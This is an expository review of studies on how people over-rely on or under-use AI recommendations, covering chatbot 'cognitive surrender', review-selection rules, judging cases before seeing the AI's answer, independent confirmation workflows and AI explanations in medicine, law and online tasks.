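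Wrong AI recommendations may also do the most damage in difficult cases. In an earlier study of liver cancer, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists working alone were right on 92% of the more straightforward cases and 76% of the difficult ones. When they used the model and it was wrong, they were right on 65% of the straightforward cases and 31% of the difficult ones. Some of this drop may not come from reliance, since the cases that mislead a model may also be harder than average for people.

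AI aids produce omission errors too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Its result is consistent with the behavior of Skitka's students, who stopped noticing events that the aid did not flag.

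### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Unlike an alarm, a chatbot will answer almost any question in sentences, and it can give reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that people respond to such a system with "cognitive surrender," adopting its answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using seven reasoning puzzles designed to bring a tempting wrong answer to mind first. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation.

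In the first experiment, people with no chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. People with access were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

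The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. As with the prescribing alerts, people gained on balance from a poor aid. On these figures, a chatbot would have raised their average score if it had been right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

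Paying participants for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right led them to reject 42% of the wrong answers they saw, up from 20%. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% of puzzles done without it under the same conditions. In another of the experiments, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, which agrees with the correlations in Skitka's table.

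Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people's choice to give no answer, an option that most such experiments leave out. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked details that online text rarely mentions so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong, and it nearly always did. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model.

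Across the conditions with no money at stake, AI access cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The drop in accuracy means the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some people must have given up a correct answer that they already had or would have reached without the AI.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. They consulted the model a little less and got more answers right than unpaid participants with access to it, but they still rarely declined to answer. Based on average results in the first of these experiments, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions and people without it about 8 cents, while answering "I don't know" every time would have avoided any loss. The researchers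 had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they did not find this. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, and the results were similar.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice in the experiment can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants who had generally found chatbots reliable had some reason to defer, and the wrong answers did not look different from right ones. The experiment shows what people do when an AI fails without warning, but not how accurate people are with AI in general. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.

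Cognitive surrender may be a new phenomenon or just a new name for automation bias. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns particular errors of omission or commission, while surrender is a broader dependence in which a person stops reasoning. But the usual definition of automation bias already covers people who use an aid's output instead of looking for information themselves. The experiments also did not observe anyone's reasoning, so a participant might have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. The main limitation is that no group used an older type of aid, so the results cannot show that chatbots affect people differently. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in its summary for managers, reports the researchers' view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That claim is too broad to rest on experiments that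 used seven puzzles with a chatbot built into the page.

Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases using their normal reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored much higher if they had simply accepted its answers. The trial did not establish why they gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions, or they may have under-relied on it by rejecting correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

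But chatbots can also mislead doctors. Another trial in the same review tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose chatbot suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions contained none. So physicians, like radiologists and students, sometimes follow bad advice from a machine, but they may not follow good advice even when they have access to an excellent model.

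### Aversion, appreciation and the label "AI"

Research on simple algorithms had already produced two findings that seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

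Dietvorst's and Logg's findings are compatible if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's generally had not. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) list several other relevant conditions from earlier research, including whether the task seems objective or subjective and whether people can override the algorithm.

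Their own experiment tested how people respond to errors by a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

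More errors therefore led to less use, as algorithm aversion predicts, but the reaction was mild. If participants had cared only about the money and expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, from the best group to the worst. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. The low bids for the most reliable tool are harder to interpret, because participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted their ability to write good ones.

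Experiments can test more directly whether people treat AI differently by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. In one such experiment, cited by Sánchez, incorrect advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. By contrast, Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck, as summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), found that simply knowing that advice came from an AI could trigger over-reliance in risky decisions, even when the advice conflicted with other information or with the person's own interest.

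The label therefore has no consistent effect. Its effect may depend on which human the AI is compared with, since a physician has good reason to listen to an expert colleague. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues might have done just as badly if they had thought the wrong ratings came from a senior radiologist.

Studies of how far people move towards advice suggest a stronger response to AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The tasks and participants also differed, so the gap may not be due to the AI. If the AI's estimates were better than the doctors' own, the doctors were also right to move further.

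### Five differences between the aids

None of the experiments above had the same reviewers assess the same cases with both a conventional aid and an AI aid. The aids clearly differ, but how each difference affects reliance is much less certain. The table compares conventional aids with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. An AI tool that only marks a region on a scan is more like a conventional aid.

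| Feature | Conventional aid | Generative AI | Evidence that the difference changes reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of output | Alarm, alert or score | Answer or draft, often with reasons | Argued, with no direct comparison |
| Breadth of task | One task | Almost any question | Argued, with no direct comparison |
| Predictability of errors | Often follow from a known rule | May fail on easy tasks and succeed on hard ones | One experiment, no clear effect on use |
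| Cost of checking | Often a look at another source | Can equal the cost of doing the task | Suggested by separate trials |
| Change between versions | Fixed until someone alters the rule or score | New models can make different errors | Argued, with no direct comparison |

The most obvious difference is fluent language. Sánchez finds it plausible that confident prose makes a model's answer seem more certain than it should, but notes that the studies he found had not tested this directly. A chatbot can also vary how confident it sounds and agree with its user, which an alarm cannot do. But people can over-rely on short, plain advice too. Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category, Lyell's students saw a short warning, and Marcoccia and colleagues instructed their model to answer briefly.

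Perhaps a more important difference in form is that an alarm is silent most of the time, while a chatbot answers nearly everything it is asked, including questions it cannot answer correctly. With an alarm, the reviewer may wrongly take silence as proof that all is well. With a chatbot, the reviewer has more chances to make commission errors, and the constant supply of answers may explain why participants in the film experiments stopped saying "I don't know". Reviewers can still make omission errors with a chatbot, for example when it summarises a patient's file and leaves out an allergy.

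A chatbot's record is hard to use because chatbots do so many kinds of task. After seeing a haemorrhage tool handle a thousand scans, a radiologist has some idea of how it will do on the next one. But a manager can't learn much about whether a chatbot can check a contract from seeing it write a thousand good letters. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI perform one task often fail to predict how it will do on another. They also doubt that findings about older algorithms apply to newer AI, because much of that research used advice in the form of a simple choice between a few options.

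AI models may fail at tasks people find easy and do well at tasks people find hard, an unevenness researchers call a jagged frontier. Anthis and colleagues tested whether unexpected failures reduce reliance more than expected ones by putting the failures in either the simplest or the most complex of the ten diagrams. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy-task failures and 25 cents after hard-task failures, a difference that was not significant. Easy-task failures did lower participants' general expectations of AI slightly more. But both patterns were simple to learn, because the tool failed consistently at one end of the scale. The experiment did not test failures with no apparent pattern, which are harder for a reviewer to deal with.

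Older aids were not always predictable either. Sánchez describes a commercial score for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not tell how well the score performed across all patients.

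AI has helped doctors find polyps and tumours but did not help them with complex diagnoses. Sánchez suggests this is because a diagnosis, unlike a marked region, takes about as much reasoning to check as to make. He presents this as a hypothesis because the trials differed in many other ways. It is a reasonable one, but the effort of checking can only be part of the explanation, because people also fail to check when checking is easy. Skitka's students could have checked the aid with a glance at the same screen, and Lyell's students could open the drug reference from the alert. Lyell and colleagues also varied the amount of information in each case, from six items to 17, and found no detectable effect on automation bias.

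The last difference is that AI models change between versions, which can make what a reviewer has learned about an aid outdated. A rule-based alert makes the same mistakes until someone rewrites the rule, although a fixed score can also become less accurate if the patients change. Replacing one language model with another can change the errors all at once. Someone who had learned from Step 3.5 Flash never to trust an AI about film details would reject many correct answers from the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried. None of these experiments replaced the aid partway through, so they do not show how quickly reviewers adjust. A hospital that updates its model should repeat its test with seeded errors, because the old catch rate measured how well reviewers caught the old model's mistakes.

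## Choosing which cases people review and when they see the AI's answer

In most of the experiments described so far, a person looked at every case. An organisation can instead send people only some of the AI's recommendations and let the rest take effect unreviewed. It can also decide whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after they judge the case themselves. Both choices affect how much time reviewers need. A radiologist who must write down her own reading of each scan before seeing the tool's answer will get through fewer scans, so the hospital must either hire more radiologists or leave more scans unreviewed.

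### The cost of reviewing everything

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on full review. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

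| Comparison | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

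People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer usually does. Only 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. In those tasks the combination did better than either alone, but that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

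People and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI to begin with. One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and a person who mostly keeps her own answers will end up close to her own accuracy. That loses little accuracy if she is the better judge and a lot if the AI is. But it can't explain why the two together beat both people and the AI at classifying birds, which required people to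 have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The loss estimate comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of that work. The agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring, since the two share almost no studies.

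Both analyses looked at having people and AI handle different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had set this division in advance, too few to show a clear gain. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this as an idea to test in future experiments.

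A hospital can't decide what to do from these averages alone, because results varied greatly between experiments and most experiments counted all errors equally. Still, the averages are a good reason not to assume that sending every case to a person is the safe option.

### When a review is worth having

Whether a review improves accuracy depends on how many of the recommendations that reach the reviewer are wrong. Call that share q. Suppose that the decision is yes or no, and that the reviewer rejects a share H of the wrong recommendations and a share F of the correct ones. For each case reviewed, she corrects qH errors on average and creates (1 − q)F new ones. She does more good than harm when

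q > F / (H + F).

The radiologists in the earlier example with 200 scans rejected 20% of the tool's wrong answers and 7.5% of its correct ones. At those rates, their review improves accuracy only if the tool is wrong on more than 27% of the scans they review. It was wrong on 20%, so their review lowered accuracy. If the hospital could identify the scans the tool was most likely to get wrong and have the radiologists review only those, they could improve accuracy without getting better at reviewing.

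The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If letting a wrong recommendation through does k times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the condition becomes q > F / (kH + F). If k is 10, these rather poor reviewers would be worth having wherever the tool was wrong on more than about 4% of scans. An organisation therefore has good reason to select a case for review when the tool is more likely to be wrong or when an error would do more harm.

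A person who reviews a random tenth of the cases will miss about nine-tenths of the AI's errors. But a random sample provides an estimate of how often the AI is wrong across all cases, including those where its confidence is high, which no other form of selective review does. If experts independently check 500 random cases and find 10 errors, the true error rate is probably between 1.1% and 3.6%. A bank could use this kind of estimate to judge whether it is wrongly approving loans that no one reviews.

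An organisation that selects cases by stakes can write the rule in advance, for example that an officer must review every loan above a certain sum. The rule doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. But the model may get most large loans right, so the officer may see very few errors and stop looking for them. The stakes also aren't always known beforehand. A scan that the tool has marked as clear is an emergency if the tool has missed a bleed. None of the experiments in this section tested random or stakes-based selection, so the case for each rests on reasoning like this.

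### Sending people the cases where the AI's confidence is low

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, so the score is an obvious way to select cases. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using questions on general and specialist knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence, and more than 420 online workers took part. On 952 test questions, the model's most common answer was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer 49.9%.

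The researchers then used rules based on the confidence scores to replace some of the model's answers with the workers'. The best rules raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 questions. The study was far too small to show that a gain this small was real.

Even perfect selection would have raised accuracy only to about 78%, because the workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The rules fell far short of that because the model was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating the two. A better signal would have been most valuable there, because human and AI errors overlapped least on those questions.

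The questions on which the model was least confident were also hard for people. On a test set of 122 of these questions, the model answered 37.7% correctly and unaided workers 28.4%, so handing them over to the workers would have lowered accuracy. Choosing which cases to hand over requires finding those that the person is more likely than the AI to get right, and a low confidence score shows at most that the AI is likely to be wrong.

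Xu and colleagues also showed workers the model's two most likely answers to these questions, each with a short explanation. The workers' accuracy rose to 38.3%, which beat the model by less than one question. They got about 12 more questions right, and the model had also got about eight of those right. Their accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. The suggestions may also have helped a little with the model's errors, but the 5.3-point improvement on those questions was not statistically significant. Workers tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

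In another version, the model split each question into smaller tasks, about nine on average, and workers answered those on which its confidence was below 0.8. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three of the question sets, did not improve it on the deception set, and lowered it by 42 points on a set of advanced science questions. The 122 questions were spread over eight sets, so each of these figures is based on few questions. In one deception question, about a gardening conversation in which an AI might have been behaving suspiciously, the model produced tasks about gardening, and none of them had the worker judge the AI's behavior.

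### Why reviewers did better in the court study

Worledge and colleagues got a better result from full review. After creating the reference answers described earlier for debt cases, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each student 12 cases. Some students worked alone. Others had an AI assistant that marked each of seven legal requirements as satisfied or not and quoted the passages in the court file supporting its answer. Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right on about 88%, the assistant alone on 93% and assisted students on 94%. Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students working alone and took 26% less time. Their small lead over the assistant was not statistically significant, but their review did not lower its accuracy.

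Worledge and colleagues report that law students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes. This seems to contradict the study of online workers because the two studies used different measures. Xu and colleagues asked whether seeing the AI's answers made people more accurate on the questions it got wrong. By that measure, the law students did slightly worse with the assistant, since students working without it tended to do a little better on the requirements it got wrong. The court study therefore also found over-reliance, but the effect was small compared with the benefit of the assistant's correct answers.

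The law students probably caught most of the mistakes because they could do the task. They were right on 88% of requirements without help, while the online workers were right on 28% of the low-confidence questions. A person who would have found the right answer alone may notice that the AI got it wrong. The students also reviewed everything, including many straightforward requirements, while the workers saw only the questions that were hardest for the model.

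The effort of checking also differed. A case file ran to about 55 pages, and a quotation let the student go straight to the relevant line. Most of the largest time savings came on requirements that meant searching several pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI where a person can verify an answer faster than she could find it. When an AI explains why an answer to a science question is correct, a worker can verify much less, since she can't tell a good explanation from a bad one if she doesn't know the science.

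This doesn't prove which difference mattered most. The court study had no group that received recommendations without quotations, and few of the cases had defects. Assisted students found 17 of the 18 inconsistencies between the sum first claimed and the sum requested in the judgment, while unaided students found 11. Of the 19 instances of missing evidence for the debtor's address, assisted students found 12 and unaided students found 13. A couple of cases either way would change the second comparison.

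### Judging the case before seeing the answer

The organisation also has to decide when reviewers see the AI's answer. If they see it before judging the case themselves, it can act as an anchor, pulling their judgement towards it. Cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think, is meant to prevent this. Doctors used forcing steps before AI aids were common, such as checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. It argued that people rarely examine each recommendation, because most thinking is quick and relies on rules of thumb. Instead, they accept or reject advice based on a general impression of the AI's competence. Forcing steps should lead them to look at the case itself.

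Their analysis covered 199 American online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then pick a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note when its confidence was low. The others had one of three forcing steps: they made their own decision first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

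| Choice of ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. The averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, so people seem to have become more reluctant to accept good advice as well as bad. This trade is worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

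The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think in some way, but only weakly supports making them commit to an answer first. Workers found the designs with forcing steps more complex, and workers who had more trust in a design, or liked it more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose the system its radiologists preferred might therefore choose the one that misled them most. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

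A trial with medical participants gave a much less encouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

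Participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, so the people who answered first must have agreed with it in their final answers on 48% of the sounds. Their initial answers had not become less accurate over the session and were right more often than their final ones, because they changed some correct answers to match the AI's.

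The gap of 12.5 points is about one heart sound in ten per person, and with only 24 people in each group it is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups, but it is still safer to conclude only that judging first did not help, not that it does harm. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was broken, so they can't say how much of the result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatch.

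Schlicker and colleagues have a tentative explanation. As the AI disagreed with them more often, the participants who judged first became less confident in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that their own performance was getting worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

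The results of the two experiments are compatible. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI missed an ingredient that was plainly on the plate, so a worker who looked properly could be sure that the AI was wrong. Participants in the trial could not be that sure about a faint heart murmur, and nobody told them which of their answers were correct. A reviewer who judges first forms her own opinion, but she will keep it only if she has some reason to think it is better than the AI's. The AI's error rate was also steady in the meal experiment, while in the trial the AI started well and then got worse.

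### Comparing independent judgements

If people form good judgements and then abandon them, one remedy is to stop them from revising. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual use of AI as an adviser because the result then depends on how well people tell good advice from bad, which they do poorly. It proposes a workflow called the hybrid confirmation tree.

In one arrangement, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and the person doesn't see the AI's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that person's answer is final. This means at least one person always reaches the final answer independently. Screening programmes that use AI as one of two readers work in a similar way.

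Suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are unrelated. The workflow gets a case right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person sides with the right one:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah.

With people right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this comes to 82.6%, better than either.

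Berger and colleagues tested the workflow on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions in total, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy images, deepfake videos and rearrest. They simulated it by combining answers people had given without AI with the AI's answers in every possible pairing, then compared the results with decisions people had made with AI advice. The workflow was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

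The workflow's advantage came from how each method settles disagreements. When the AI was right and contradicted a person's first answer, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people often got the same cases wrong as the AI. The second-person workflow was therefore about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 77% of cases, so the workflow was more accurate overall. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI was right on fewer than about 53% of cases.

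The workflow does well partly because people in these collections were unwilling to change their minds. The radiologists in the example with 200 scans were more flexible, switching to the tool's answer on 70% of the scans where only the tool was right. If the hospital introduced the workflow and the second radiologist sided with the right answer as often as people did in Berger's data, about 158 of the 200 scans would end up correct. That is hardly better than the 156 the radiologists got right with advice and slightly worse than the tool's 160, and the hospital would have paid for a second reading of 60 scans.

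One weakness of the comparison is that the workflow uses more human time than the adviser method, and Berger and colleagues did not test the adviser method with the same extra hours. To use those hours well, they suggest having junior staff make the first judgement and keeping senior staff for disagreements. Pairing a weak first judge with a strong second one raised accuracy by 17 points over giving the weak judge AI advice. With a weak second judge, the workflow did slightly worse than advice. The workflow also did worse than advice in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgement was little better than chance.

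Independent comparison does not protect cases well against a broken AI, but it lets the organisation find out about the problem much sooner. If the AI is always wrong, as in the last block of the heart-sound trial, an answer is correct only when both people are right. With people who are right 80% of the time, accuracy would be 64%, about the same as for the participants who saw the AI first. However, these people would disagree with the AI on 26% of cases when its accuracy was 90%, and on 80% when its accuracy was zero. A manager who saw the rate triple would know that something had changed, even if no individual reviewer had noticed. A hospital can get the same warning from reviewers who judge first and may revise after seeing the AI's answer, as long as it records their first answers.

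### Choosing by accuracy, time and stakes

How much people should review depends mostly on how accurate they are compared with the AI. If they are as accurate as the AI or have information it lacks, there is a good case for reviewing everything. Otherwise, reviewing every case will probably make decisions worse on average. The organisation could then let routine recommendations take effect without review and send people only the cases where the stakes are high or the AI's confidence is low. Before using confidence to select cases, it should have people judge a set of low-confidence cases without the AI's help, to see whether they do better than the AI. It also needs people to review a random sample of the remaining cases, because the AI's confident errors will not show up otherwise.

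Showing the AI's answer first can save time. Suppose a court has 1,000 cases and each takes four minutes, the average for the Los Angeles attorneys. Reviewing them all unaided would take 67 hours. If AI advice saved as much time as it did for the law students, the work would take about 49 hours. If people judged every case independently and a second person reviewed 30% of them, it would take about 87 hours. In 49 hours, the court could review all 1,000 cases with the AI's answer in view, or about 570 with independent judgements. Showing the answer first is attractive if each recommendation comes with evidence that a reviewer can check quickly. It also suits emergencies, since a patient with a fresh bleed cannot wait for a second reviewer.

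High stakes justify slower methods, but the right one depends on which mistake would do more harm. The confirmation tree is promising if the worst outcome is that people ignore good advice, because it helps them make better use of the AI's correct answers. In its basic form, it is a poor choice if the greater danger is accepting a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, people using the tree did worse than people given ordinary advice, and fell even further behind people working alone. A hospital mainly worried about missed bleeds could keep the independent readings but change the rule so that a scan goes to a senior radiologist whenever either the first reader or the tool reports a bleed. Only scans where neither reports a bleed would be closed without another look.

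## Choosing how the AI presents its advice

Quotations from the case file may have helped the law students in the court study catch the AI's mistakes, so an organisation also has to decide what reviewers see alongside the AI's answer. The AI can give reasons, state its confidence, respond to the reviewer's own opinion, or lay out the evidence without recommending anything. Each choice changes how often people follow the AI. A good choice leads them to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

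### Explanations

An explanation ought to help people spot a bad recommendation, because the reasons for it should look wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the early evidence for this was weak. The experiments in which explanations had made people more accurate used an AI that was more accurate than the people were. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

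Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided workers 82%. Workers who saw the recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

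On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working without the AI got those cases right, so its mistakes may have been obvious enough to make people wary of it.

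Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. Workers then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves. When an expert wrote these explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of workers called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. As in the meal experiment, people's preferences did not reliably show which kind of help made them more accurate.

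That study used a kind of text classifier that large language models have since overtaken, but the more recent *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier, found a similar result.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. If a loan officer expects the model to be wrong on one application in 20, and each check takes ten minutes, she expects to spend 200 minutes for every error she finds. If the explanation points her to a line in a bank statement that she can check in one minute, that falls to 20 minutes. If the explanation takes as long to check as the original task, she has no more reason to check the answer than she had without it.

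Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but not in small mazes, which people could solve easily. It had no clear effect in medium ones. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but took a lot of work to follow, and people who saw it over-relied about as much as those with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

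This account fits most of the other results. Judging a beer review took workers about 17 seconds, so highlighted words could save them very little time, while a quotation from a court file saves a long search. But effort alone does not explain why Bansal's workers accepted more wrong answers when they were given explanations, rather than about the same number. A written argument can be convincing even when its conclusion is wrong. The mazes were unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with a fault that anyone who looked could see, such as a path through a wall. A language model can justify a wrong diagnosis fluently, without any fault that is so easy to spot.

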